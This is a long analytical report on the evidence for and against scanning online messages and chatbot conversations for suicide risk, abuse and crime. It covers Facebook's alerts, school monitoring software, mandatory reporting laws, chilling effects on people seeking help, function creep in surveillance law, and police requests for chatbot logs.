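### What happened after Facebook's alerts

Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide risk on a large scale in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Its software scored posts, comments and live videos, and trained staff reviewed those with the highest scores. They could show the user a helpline or suggest contacting a friend, and they called local emergency services if the danger seemed immediate.

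Facebook's engineers found that friends' comments, such as those asking if the person was all right, were a strong signal of suicide risk. The comments helped the software tell a real crisis from a joke about homework making someone want to die. A company scanning private chatbot logs has no such comments to use.

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people worldwide over the previous year. Some were probably in mortal danger, and a quick visit may have saved them, but the total counts visits and doesn't show how many suicides were prevented. That December the *New York Times* reported that police in Ohio, acting on a call from Facebook, had taken a woman to hospital for an evaluation although she told them she was not suicidal. In 2019 Ian Barnett and John Torous argued in a medical journal that Facebook was in effect running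 a public health screening programme without publishing the information doctors would need to judge it.

Facebook could have tested whether its alerts helped without withholding help from anyone in obvious danger. Users who score just above the alert threshold are much like those who score just below it, so Facebook could have compared what happened to the two groups. It has not published such a comparison. OpenAI, which periodically reviews its own thresholds, could do the same, but it hasn't published one so far either.

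### School monitoring in the United States

For years, American schools have scanned what children write. Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian search pupils' school accounts and devices for signs of suicide, violence and other dangers. Around 1,500 districts use Gaggle, according to Newsday.

Some alerts have probably saved lives. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that software in Neosho, Missouri, had flagged a 16-year-old's message to a friend. Police woke her mother, who found that the girl had taken an overdose. The girl reached hospital in time. The vendor Gaggle claims to have saved thousands of lives, but it can't know what would have happened without its alerts, and it has a product to sell.

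The Associated Press used public records to check what the software Gaggle was flagging in Lawrence, Kansas. According to Deepfake Watch, Gaggle raised more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and nearly two-thirds were non-issues, including over 200 alerts caused by homework. A precision of about a third is respectable for this kind of software, but it means schools looked into about 800 pieces of children's writing unnecessarily.

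In Vancouver, Washington, the software raised suicide alerts about over 1,000 documents and violence alerts about almost 800. According to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, the Associated Press and the *Seattle Times* found that many of the alerts were serious, but many were false. One pupil had to see the principal because of a scene in a short story. The district also accidentally gave the reporters almost 3,500 sensitive documents about pupils when it answered a records request. *Newsday* says the documents were stored without a password.

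The consequences depend heavily on who receives the alert. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, school safety officers received nearly 500 alerts in four years. Fortune (2025) reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows compulsory psychiatric evaluation. Officials considered those children to be in danger, but these figures don't show whether they were right or whether hospital helped. Sam Boyd of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says a very high number of children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging.

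The worst documented outcome followed a joke by a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. She made an offensive remark while chatting online with classmates who had been teasing her, and her school's monitoring software flagged it. According to her mother, quoted in the Associated Press article *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*, police arrested, interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a jail cell. The adults who handled the alert did nearly all the damage. The software had correctly found a message that sounded threatening, and a better classifier might well have flagged it too.

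Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reviewed this kind of monitoring in 2023. School staff told them it had identified pupils at imminent risk whom nobody would otherwise have noticed, but the researchers found very little evidence on how accurate the software is or whether it reduces suicide. The lack of a good study is hard to excuse when 1,500 districts use a single product. Districts adopted monitoring at different times, so researchers could compare changes in suicide attempts in schools with and without it.

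### Police visits and compulsory treatment

When a company sends a case to the police, officers usually do a welfare check, going to the person's home to see whether they are safe. Officers can physically interrupt a suicide attempt, which an on-screen message cannot do. There are few controlled studies of these visits. Randomly deciding whom to visit would be unethical in the clearest emergencies, but might not be in the doubtful cases that make up most flags.

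The visits can also be deadly. In June 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, while checking on her. He said she came towards him with a knife. The *Washington Post* counted 178 people whom American police shot and killed between 2019 and 2021 after somebody called to get them help. Such deaths are very rare among these calls, but the chance that a flagged person would have died without a visit may also be very small.

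There is better evidence on involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation, which often follows a visit. In 2025 Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied it in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there commit patients much more readily than others, and patients are assigned to doctors largely by chance, so the researchers could compare similar patients who received different decisions. Among people whom some doctors would have committed and others would have sent home, hospitalisation more than doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months. It also nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime.

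The study doesn't apply to people whom any doctor would admit, and they may benefit greatly from being admitted. But a scanner would add the doubtful cases, because families, friends and doctors already notice many of the obvious ones.

### Why a helpline can tolerate false alarms

Supporters of scanning reasonably reply that the arithmetic matters only if false alarms do harm. If one flag in 860 is right, acting on flags is worthwhile as long as the benefit of a right one is more than about 860 times the harm of a wrong one. Showing someone a helpline number they don't need takes a few seconds of their time and may irritate them, so it is easily worthwhile even if it seldom saves anyone. A police visit frightens people and occasionally injures or kills them, so it would need a much more reliable flag. The section "Does being watched keep people from asking for help?" covers whether even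 mild responses make people stop confiding.

Gentle responses also have some experimental support. In 2019 Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock published a randomised trial on Koko, an app for emotional support. When a classifier judged users to be in crisis, some received a short automated exercise about whatever was keeping them from contacting a crisis service. A few hours later they were 23 per cent more likely than the others to say they had used one. Only 41 per cent of participants answered the follow-up, and the trial didn't measure suicide attempts. Still, the result is encouraging because the trial tested what the chatbot laws mostly require.

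Alerting a friend or parent is riskier than showing the user a crisis line number, and the risk depends on the family. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She had people around her who would have acted, so hers is about the strongest kind of case for scanning, because a message to one of them might have saved her life.

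But one of the teenagers invented for the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests was a 14-year-old with an abusive father. The tester playing her typed that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The Institute counted the missing alert as a failure in this case too, though an alert could have put a real child in more danger.

A person could check before anyone takes a drastic step, but that would require many reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of ChatGPT's 1.2 million flagged users would take about 5,000 full-time reviewers, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up. Those reviewers only read chats, while counsellors on 988, the American crisis line, talk to callers and can ask about means, plans and who else is at home. They involve the emergency services in fewer than 2 per cent of calls.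 If a chatbot connects a willing user to one of these counsellors, the counsellor can judge the danger far better than a reviewer reading a log, and the user knows that it is happening.

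## Does being watched keep people from asking for help?

A chatbot user can get a helpline message or a police visit only after typing something alarming. Critics of scanning think that some people who expect a company to tell the police, their parents or their employer will keep quiet about suicidal thoughts, abuse, drug use or unwanted sexual urges. Those people would then miss the help that reporting was supposed to bring.

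Scanning keeps people from asking for help only if they know or suspect that somebody else may find out, mind enough to say less, and have nowhere better to say it. The suspicion can have this effect even when it is wrong, so a company that reports very few people may discourage many more from speaking. This objection applies mainly to software that reads conversations. When image-matching software deters someone from sending abuse images, it prevents a crime, as lawmakers intended.

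Doctors, therapists and shelters have worked under reporting rules for decades, so most of the direct evidence comes from them.

### What people tell doctors, therapists and employers

Carol Ford and colleagues' *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) describes a randomised trial in which 562 pupils at three Californian high schools heard a recording of a doctor's appointment. Each pupil heard one of three versions, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

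Of the pupils whose doctor said nothing about confidentiality, 39 per cent were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health. Among those whose doctor promised confidentiality, either completely or with exceptions, 46.5 per cent were willing. The promises made a bigger difference to whether pupils would come back. 53 per cent would return to the doctor who didn't mention confidentiality, 62 per cent to the one who named exceptions, and 72 per cent to the one who promised complete secrecy.

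So the exceptions put off about one pupil in ten, but a doctor who admitted to them still did better than one who said nothing. A chatbot company that explains plainly when it would tell somebody might therefore discourage fewer users from confiding than one that leaves them to guess. The comparison isn't exact, because many chatbot users already assume that nobody is listening, and they would learn from an explanation that they have less privacy than they thought. The pupils were also answering an anonymous questionnaire about an imagined visit, so the trial shows that the doctor's words changed what they expected to do, but can't show what a pupil in a crisis would do.

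*Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 pupils in Massachusetts, found that 58 per cent had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25 per cent would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out.

Employers can have an even larger effect. A 2011 study by Christopher Warner and colleagues compared two health forms given to soldiers from one US Army brigade after a deployment. The army could link the routine screening form to the soldier, but the other form was anonymous. Reports of depression, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and interest in treatment were two to four times as common on the anonymous form. This is stronger evidence than the Californian trial in one respect, because the soldiers were describing their own symptoms. However, they had careers at stake in a way that most chatbot users don't. The anonymous form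 also couldn't help the soldiers who filled it in, whereas a chatbot can give a helpline number to someone it can't identify.

Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent feared consequences outside the therapy room, above all compulsory admission to hospital, and far fewer mentioned shame. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospital were reduced or the therapist explained clearly what would lead to admission. Everyone in the study had concealed suicidal thoughts, so it doesn't measure how common concealment is.

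What happens during one crisis may affect whether a person asks for help in the next. *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* includes people whose care began when someone else judged them to be at risk and police or an ambulance came. They describe treatment by police that ranged from hostile to kind. One participant said officers beat and handcuffed them without asking a question, which left them very frightened, but also remembered two other officers who simply talked to them. These people all received care, so their accounts can't show how many others now avoid crisis lines altogether.

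### Reporting laws and survivors of violence

In California, health workers who treat an injury they suspect came from an assault must tell the police, whatever the patient wants. Kentucky has required anyone with reasonable cause to suspect abuse to report it. Supporters argue that such laws help people who can't ask for help themselves and spare victims the burden of making the accusation.

Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed 2,462 survivors who had contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. More than a third had sought less help because of reporting laws. About 8 per cent, or some 200 people, had been the subject of a report, and of these 51 per cent said it had made their situation much worse and 12 per cent a little worse. Young people seem to be more wary. In a hotline survey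 described in Youth Today's *Domestic violence survivors say mandatory reporting laws made their lives worse* (2017), one survivor in three had not asked somebody for help because of these laws, and among those under 18 the figure was 48 per cent.

The survey recruited people who called a hotline, so it misses anyone the laws kept from asking for help at all. It also misses people who no longer needed a hotline because a report had helped them so much.

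The best counter-evidence comes from Norway. For *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence* (2025), Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar questioned 86 victims, 39 of whom had experienced a report. Most of the 39 said they were better off overall. In a Kentucky study, 75 per cent of the 24 participants said the same, and only one said she was worse off. Vølstad and her co-authors also cite a review that found victims generally support reporting laws and criticised researchers for emphasising the minority who oppose them.

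Withholding information can also do harm. Of the people killed by their partners in Norway between 1990 and 2020, 70 per cent had been in contact with help services beforehand. Professionals passed on information about the risk in only 21 per cent of those cases.

The Norwegian and American findings are compatible, because a law can help most of the people it reaches and still keep others away. Vølstad and colleagues studied what happened to people after a report, and recruited them through shelters, police districts and a treatment service. Another Kentucky study asked 388 women in shelters whether knowing about the reporting law beforehand would have affected them. About 60 per cent said they would have been less likely to go to a doctor or a therapist, and 39 per cent would have been put off a domestic violence programme.

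Norwegian law covers only severe or persistent violence that a person believes is certain or most likely to occur, and it lets that person prevent the violence without calling the police.

*It Would've Been So Beautiful* (Shaw, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how deterrence works, based on interviews with 21 people who were sexually assaulted as teenagers in one American state. Reporting rules contributed to 16 of them not seeking formal help, and were the main reason for nine of those. Two others got medical care without knowing about the rules and said they would have stayed away if they had known. The rules made no difference to the remaining three.

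They feared the police, their parents and losing control over what happened next. Several had only a vague idea of the law. One woman, who had not heard of mandatory reporting, nearly told her school social worker about the abuse but suspected the social worker would call her mother or the police. She thought she would probably have gone to the police or a hospital if the choice had been hers. Others waited until they were 18 to tell anyone.

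A sample of 21 volunteers, most of them recruited through rape crisis centres and similar organisations, can't show how common this is, and some were recalling events from decades earlier. But the pattern matters for chatbots because a vague belief was enough to keep people from asking for help. A company can't remove such a belief just by having a careful policy that few users have read.

### Treatment for people attracted to children

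Some men who have abused a child, or fear they might, want treatment. The evidence on whether reporting laws keep them away comes mostly from one clinic. Maryland's reporting law had covered suspicions that arose from examining a child, and in 1988 and 1989 the state extended it to what adult patients admitted about themselves. Fred Berlin, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, compared his clinic's records before and after. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*, admissions of abuse committed during treatment fell from about 21 a year to none after the 1988 change. Over the previous decade, 73 abusers had referred themselves for treatment, about seven a year, but none did after the 1989 change.

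When Berlin returned to the subject in *Mandatory Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse* (Psychiatric Times, 2014), the number was still close to zero. By contrast, he notes, most states don't require therapists to report patients who possess abuse images, and some men who collected them compulsively did come for treatment.

Hardly any study in this area shows such a sharp before-and-after change, and this one records what patients did rather than what they said they would do. But it has no comparison group, some of the men may have found help in another state, and Berlin was defending his own clinic's way of working. It also doesn't show that fewer children were abused while the men could talk freely. Virginia Weisz, a lawyer who taught psychiatrists about reporting, told the Los Angeles Times that therapists tend to see their patient's side but also have a responsibility to victims. She suggested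 that the authorities should count a man's decision to seek therapy strongly in his favour. Berlin thinks reporting has done a great deal of good when the information comes from a child or a worried relative.

Fear of being reported also affects people who have done nothing. *Primary Health Professionals’ Beliefs, Experiences, and Willingness to Treat Minor-Attracted Persons* describes people who avoid help because they think a professional will report them just for being attracted to minors, and some professionals say they would.

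Since 2005 Germany's Dunkelfeld project, named after the "dark field" of crimes unknown to the police, has offered confidential treatment to people attracted to children. German therapists who break confidentiality commit an offence, except when there is an acute danger of a serious crime. By the end of 2016 the project in Berlin had assessed 1,006 people. Probably few of them would have come to a clinic that had to report them.

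It is much less certain that the treatment prevents abuse. Beier, Nentzl and colleagues interviewed 56 former patients an average of about six years after treatment (*Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, 2024). Of the 26 who had abused a child before, two said they had done so again, and none of the others had started. But 89 per cent of those who had used abuse images were using them again, although the material was less severe.

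König (2025), in *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach*, objects that there was no control group, that the men had strong reasons to understate their offences, and that anonymity stops researchers from checking criminal records. More than half of those who completed treatment weren't in the follow-up. König also suspects that treatment may make some low-risk men worse. He doubts that anonymity is necessary, since all the patients at a similar clinic in Zurich willingly gave their names.

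Beier, von Heyden and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the 'Dunkelfeld'*, reply that court records miss most offences, so patients' own accounts are the only useful measure. They also say that confidentiality makes face-to-face therapy and medication possible, while countries with broad reporting duties often have to rely on anonymous online programmes. An outside evaluation, including a randomised trial, was to run until 30 June 2026, according to the Bundestag, the German parliament.

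König's objections are stronger against the claim that the therapy works than against the claim that confidentiality brings people in. A trial of the therapy wouldn't settle the second claim, because every patient in it would already have accepted a confidential service. Confidentiality also doesn't keep everyone in treatment. The review *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* describes an outpatient service where 59 of the 122 people offered an assessment dropped out before completing treatment.

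The German results also support an argument for scanning. If nearly nine in ten former users of abuse images go back to them, therapy can't replace hash matching. Therapy and hash matching don't conflict much, since hash matching doesn't read text. A text classifier, however, might well flag a message in which a man asks for help.

### Searching and reading after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Researchers could then check whether people changed what they read and searched for, without relying on what people said about themselves.

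Jonathon Penney's 2016 study covered 32 months of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views fell by roughly 20 per cent after the 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Reading an encyclopedia article is lawful and most of the readers were not under suspicion, so this is a chilling effect in the strict sense.

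Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google search data from eleven countries for 282 terms that volunteers had rated for sensitivity. After publicity about spies hunting terrorists, people searched less for terms that they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Outside the United States, they also searched less for personally sensitive terms. The second result is closer to the worry about chatbots, because it suggests that the publicity also discouraged people from looking up private matters.

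Both studies compare one period with another, so anything else that changed in mid-2013 could have contributed. The Boston Marathon bombing, seven weeks before the disclosures, had probably sent many people to articles on terrorism, and readership was likely to decline somewhat afterwards. Penney's comparison with other groups of articles weakens that explanation. Some readers may also have switched to a private browser or another search engine rather than stopped looking for information.

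Sören Preibusch, however, reported in 2015 that interest in privacy and privacy tools rose only briefly after the disclosures, and that people's behaviour hardly changed despite continuing news coverage. This is hard to reconcile with a broad retreat from the internet, but people could still have avoided a few sensitive subjects.

In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, about six in ten pupils agreed that they did not share their true thoughts because they knew somebody was monitoring what they did online. They may have been holding back jokes or complaints about teachers as much as cries for help, but the figure is still uncomfortable for schools that use monitoring software to find suicidal pupils.

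### What people expect of a chatbot

Many people now take such problems to a chatbot. Ryan McBain and colleagues found in 2025 that 13 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Among those aged 18 to 21, the figure was 22 per cent.

Privacy is only one reason people turn to chatbots for help. They also value a service that is free, immediate and available at three in the morning. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers in 2025 why they used AI companions, only 12 per cent chose being able to say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. But scanning rules are meant to find the people with the most to hide, who are probably a minority.

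Interviews suggest what this minority has in mind. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), participants often said they told chatbots things they wouldn't tell another person because it felt private and nobody judged them. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders, some participants had told a chatbot things they weren't comfortable telling their therapists. If they are right about why they confided in chatbots, requiring chatbots to report what therapists must report would remove the difference that led them to do so.

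Many people who use chatbots for their mental health don't realize that medical confidentiality doesn't protect what they type. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), based on 21 interviews with American users, found that most didn't know what happened to their information, and some believed that medical privacy law covered it. Yet none wanted to stop using the chatbots, and several felt they had nowhere else to get help.

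That is the most direct evidence against a chilling effect on chatbot use, but the participants may either not care much who sees their conversations or never have imagined that anyone would look. The second explanation fits the finding that many assumed no outsider would be interested. A visit from the police would change their minds only in the second case. The study also recruited people who were still using chatbots, so it missed anyone who had already stopped over privacy.

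A 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues tested something close to human review. An animated interviewer on a screen asked 239 people health questions. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid to disclose and showed sadness more openly, and observers rated them as more willing to talk about themselves. The participants were laboratory volunteers who faced no threat of a call to the police. But the experiment isolates the effect of believing that a person is on the other side, which many chatbot users would come to believe if companies explained how they review flagged conversations.

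More recent work has mostly asked people to predict their own behaviour. *LLMs for health* (2026) had participants rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to share information such as medical data with a chatbot in more and less sensitive situations. Such ratings are useful for comparing topics, but they are a weak guide to what people will type in a crisis, when caution may matter less or fear may matter more.

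The natural test would be to see whether people said less to ChatGPT after OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might refer users who threatened others to the police. Total use shows no sign of this, as weekly users kept growing over the following year, which included the news about Tumbler Ridge.

Total use is the wrong measure, though. If a third of the estimated 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning had stopped using ChatGPT entirely, the weekly total would have fallen by only about 0.05 per cent. Most people who stopped confiding in it would probably have kept using it for things like homework or recipes. OpenAI could look for a drop in these disclosures by running one unchanged classifier over random conversations from before and after the announcement, but it would have to separate the effect of the announcement from changes in who uses ChatGPT and how it replies.

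Some users would switch chatbots rather than stop asking for help. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used Claude for anything related to mental health because of ChatGPT's reputation and because they thought Anthropic protected data better. A person who switches from a monitored chatbot to one with no safeguards, perhaps a model running on their own computer, avoids the risk of being reported but also no longer sees the helpline message.

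### People who stay, and people who want somebody to notice

People continue to use services they know are monitored. Offenders kept sending abuse images through Facebook for years after it began scanning, and pupils still write about suicide on school accounts. Habit and convenience are strong, and a person in crisis may not think about who is reading.

Others want somebody to find out, as Adam Raine did, according to his parents' complaint. One girl in the study by Shaw and colleagues told a friend that a relative's partner had been abusing her. The friend told a teacher, and within a day the girl had faced her family, a hospital and the police. She would have stopped the process if she could, but by the time of the interview she was satisfied with how the criminal case was going. A rule that always required consent would have delayed action against her abuser.

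A reporting rule may help the people it reaches but discourage others from confiding, and a small deterrent effect can cancel out a large benefit to a few. Suppose 1,000 suicidal users would confide in a chatbot if they thought nobody else would know, and its crisis message would lead 5 per cent of them, or 50 people, to contact a helpline. If a reporting rule made a sixth of the 1,000 hold back, about the same relative gap as between the silent doctor and the reassuring ones in the Californian trial, about eight fewer people would contact a helpline. If the company then reported one in a hundred of the remaining 833, the police would hear about eight people, and each report would have to do as much good as a helpline contact just to make up the loss.

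All of these figures except the sixth are invented. A report that stops somebody from dying that night is worth many helpline contacts, and some of the people who held back might have told a friend instead. But the calculation shows that a reporting rule has a downside even if every report is accurate.

It also treats everyone who holds back alike, though their reasons differ. One of the survivors Shaw and colleagues interviewed, a Black woman, had grown up believing that the police were there for white and rich people. Another had stayed away from the hospital partly because he was doing illegal things himself. Teenagers with a violent parent have especially strong reason to fear a message to their parents. A reporting rule is likely to drive these people away first, and they have fewer other places to go.

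## Do scanning powers spread beyond their first purpose?

Some people hold back from a chatbot or messaging service because they expect its scanning to expand. A company that looks for suicidal messages this year might look for drug use next year, and a law against abuse images might later cover political leaflets. Critics of scanning consider such expansion nearly certain. Supporters reply that people could say the same of any police power. Older surveillance laws and the first years of message scanning show that these powers often spread, but not always.

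### What counts as function creep

The Dutch law professor Bert-Jaap Koops has observed that most scholars use the term "function creep" without defining it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defined it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The system comes to do a different kind of job from the one people accepted, by steps so small that nobody has to justify the change. The word "creep" is an accusation, which Koops considers useful because it alerts people that what looked like gradual growth needs debate.

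When ministers ask parliament to add a crime to a scanning law, opponents have a chance to stop it, which they lack when an agency quietly expands its scanning. In practice the two can be hard to separate. Legislators sometimes vote to legalise what an agency has already been doing quietly, and a series of open votes can create powers that no parliament would have approved all at once.

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that room for new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect repurposing rather than treat it as an exception. Scanner designers would be sensible to assume this, but it can't explain why some systems have stayed within their limits.

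Scanning can spread in three ways. Engineers can use the same technology on other content, lawmakers or officials can widen the permitted purposes, and other agencies can ask for data already collected.

### From abuse images to terrorist videos

Hash matching spread to a new use in about seven years. Microsoft and Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find abuse images. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that now runs the database. No law required this, although European governments were pressing the companies after the attacks in Paris and Brussels.

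The list then grew. At first it focused on groups under United Nations sanctions. After a gunman livestreamed part of his murder of 51 people in Christchurch in March 2019, the companies began adding footage made by attackers who belonged to no listed group, and in 2021 the Forum decided to include attackers' manifestos. The Forum announced each step, so this isn't function creep in Koops's strict sense. But no parliament voted on the list, and the public can't check what is on it.

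The move also made content harder to judge. Child abuse images are illegal for almost anyone to possess, whereas an execution video may be propaganda when one account posts it and evidence when another does. In 2017 YouTube's software removed videos that Syrian groups had posted to document atrocities. YouTube was using a classifier, but a hash list would have the same difficulty because a video's fingerprint doesn't change with who posts it or why.

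Private messages have so far stayed mostly outside this expansion. The EU's 2021 law on terrorist content covers only material shared with the public. Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require services to use accredited technology against abuse content in public and private communications, but against terrorism content only in public ones.

Some of the spread has been welcome. Since 2021, adults threatened with the publication of their intimate pictures have been able to use StopNCII, a service that computes hashes of the pictures on the victim's own device and sends them to participating companies, which use them to block matching images. The victim chooses which pictures to include.

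### Phone records and school catchment areas

Surveillance laws have expanded more easily when their purpose was vague. In 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London, the EU required telecoms companies to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The directive's stated purpose was to fight serious crime, a term it let each member state define.

The Commission reviewed the results in 2011 and found that ten countries had defined serious crime. Eight kept the records for all criminal offences, for crime prevention or for general security, and most allowed uses that went beyond the directive. Authorities requested the data about two million times a year. The Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014, partly because it set no objective limit on access and did not require a court or other independent body to approve each request first.

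National data retention laws continued, and the EU Court of Justice has since repeatedly had to rule on what governments may use the data for. In April 2024 it allowed France, under conditions, to match stored internet addresses with names to warn people who share films and music illegally. Copyright infringement is much less serious than the bombings that were used to justify retention, though the French authority learns only a name and address, which reveals much less than a record of somebody's calls.

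Critics most often cite the example of Britain's local councils. Ministers had defended the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 mainly by pointing to terrorism and organised crime, but the Act allowed covert surveillance to prevent or detect any crime. In 2008 officials from Poole Borough Council, in Dorset, secretly followed a couple and their three children for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of the school they had applied to. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in 2010 that 372 councils had carried out 8,575 operations in two years, some of them over dog fouling or the smoking ban.

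Most of this surveillance was probably lawful, and councils also used the powers against loan sharks and rogue traders. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in 2010 that Poole had broken the law because its surveillance was neither necessary nor for a proper purpose. But the Act, read literally, already covered dog fouling, so councils could use the powers against it without any change in the law.

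### Europol and the planned EU Centre

In July 2022, weeks after the Commission proposed compulsory scanning, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, met the Commission's senior home affairs official, Monique Pariat. *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* (Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini, 2023) reported that Europol asked for unfiltered access to the data that scanning would produce and for the technology to be applied to other crimes. The minutes of the meeting, released through a freedom of information request, record the view that "all data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement", according to Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, and that Europol needed good data to train algorithms.

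The police argument for unfiltered access is that a report that looks worthless to a clerk may name somebody detectives already suspect. The Stanford interviews also found that officers themselves can't easily tell which reports matter. But unfiltered access would also have given Europol the reports about holiday photos and other harmless pictures. The plan to use scanning against other crimes is the clearest evidence that critics' fears had some basis, because Europol raised it before lawmakers had approved scanning for the first crime.

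The original proposal would already have housed the EU Centre with Europol and required the two to give each other the "fullest possible access" to relevant information. *Europol is going to collect a massive collection of porn* (2022), by the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom, quotes this requirement and suggests that little would separate the two agencies.

Four years later, the negotiators have moved a long way from that. Under the provisional terms in the June 2026 note from the Council of the EU, Europol would get personal data only by making a justified request in each case. The Centre would neither keep nor forward "manifestly unfounded" reports, and would have a fundamental rights officer. In May the Council also consulted governments on requiring the Centre to count how many of Europol's requests it granted and refused, and on opening its processing logs to the European Data Protection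 Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog. No draft of the law extends scanning to other crimes.

These safeguards apply only to data that the Centre holds. Reports that are not manifestly unfounded would go to national police forces, which can share them with Europol. Europol also gets reports directly from NCMEC. Computer Weekly reports that an automated system called EU Cares has downloaded these since October 2023, compared them with Europol's files and sent them on to member states, and that it had handled 780,000 by January 2025. Europol's own assessment warned that wrong data or a wrong match could falsely identify somebody as a distributor of abuse images. After the Supervisor intervened, Europol agreed to mark doubtful data as "unconfirmed".

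The May note, however, also asked governments whether companies should keep the data their searches produce in order to answer later requests from the authorities. The law would limit how long they could keep it, but during that time the police could make other lawful requests for material that was gathered to report abuse.

Europol's past makes it reasonable to want such rules in writing. In 2012 it set up a computer system to store and filter digital material before moving it to the official databases. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, national authorities sent it vast quantities of phone records, travel data and police reports, and the system expanded far beyond its original role, according to The European Conservative's *EU Police Agency ‘Built Hidden Databases’ on Ordinary Citizens*. Correctiv's *They protect the law while breaking it* reports that staff could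 use the system to analyse identity documents, financial data and locations, including those of people not suspected of a crime, without the safeguards EU law required. The pressure for this expansion came from one attack, and the result fits Koops's definition almost exactly.

### Police, courts and chatbot logs

OpenAI has widened its rules for telling the police about its users. The rules first covered threats to other people, and OpenAI soon announced that they would also cover some suicidal teenagers. OpenAI had also started loosening its criteria for violence, but the public learned this only from the letter the company sent after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. This unannounced change is closer to function creep than the one for teenagers.

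American law requires OpenAI to report child abuse material, but there is no documented case of it voluntarily reporting a user to the police over drugs, theft or fraud. OpenAI hasn't said what its referrals were about, so outsiders can't rule out such reports. The figures that Canada's Bill C-34 would make companies publish might not give the reasons for referrals either.

Governments, meanwhile, ask for stored conversations much more often than they did. OpenAI's half-yearly reports show the growth.

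| Government requests to OpenAI | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the content of conversations | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| For account details only | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency requests | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Requests for content rose elevenfold in eighteen months, while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled. The totals are still tiny. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over conversations from 84 accounts, while about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Anthropic received two content requests covering eight accounts in the same period, after none in the previous six months.

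The reports don't list the offences, but court cases show their range. The first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data came in *U.S. v. Hoehner*, a child abuse case in Maine, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). In October 2025 federal prosecutors cited a man's ChatGPT use when they accused him of starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The same autumn, prosecutors in Missouri charged a student with vandalising 17 parked cars after police found an incriminating ChatGPT conversation on his phone. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude had no lawyer-client protection. According to TechSpot, a *Washington Post* review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years.

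Much police use of chatbot conversations is ordinary detective work. Police often find the conversation on the suspect's own phone, and lawyers interviewed in a CNN report carried by ABC17 News compared such conversations to the Google searches that have helped convict murderers. A warrant for one suspect's chats doesn't change the purpose of a safety system. But a person who confides in a chatbot about a crime creates evidence, whatever the company's policy on referrals.

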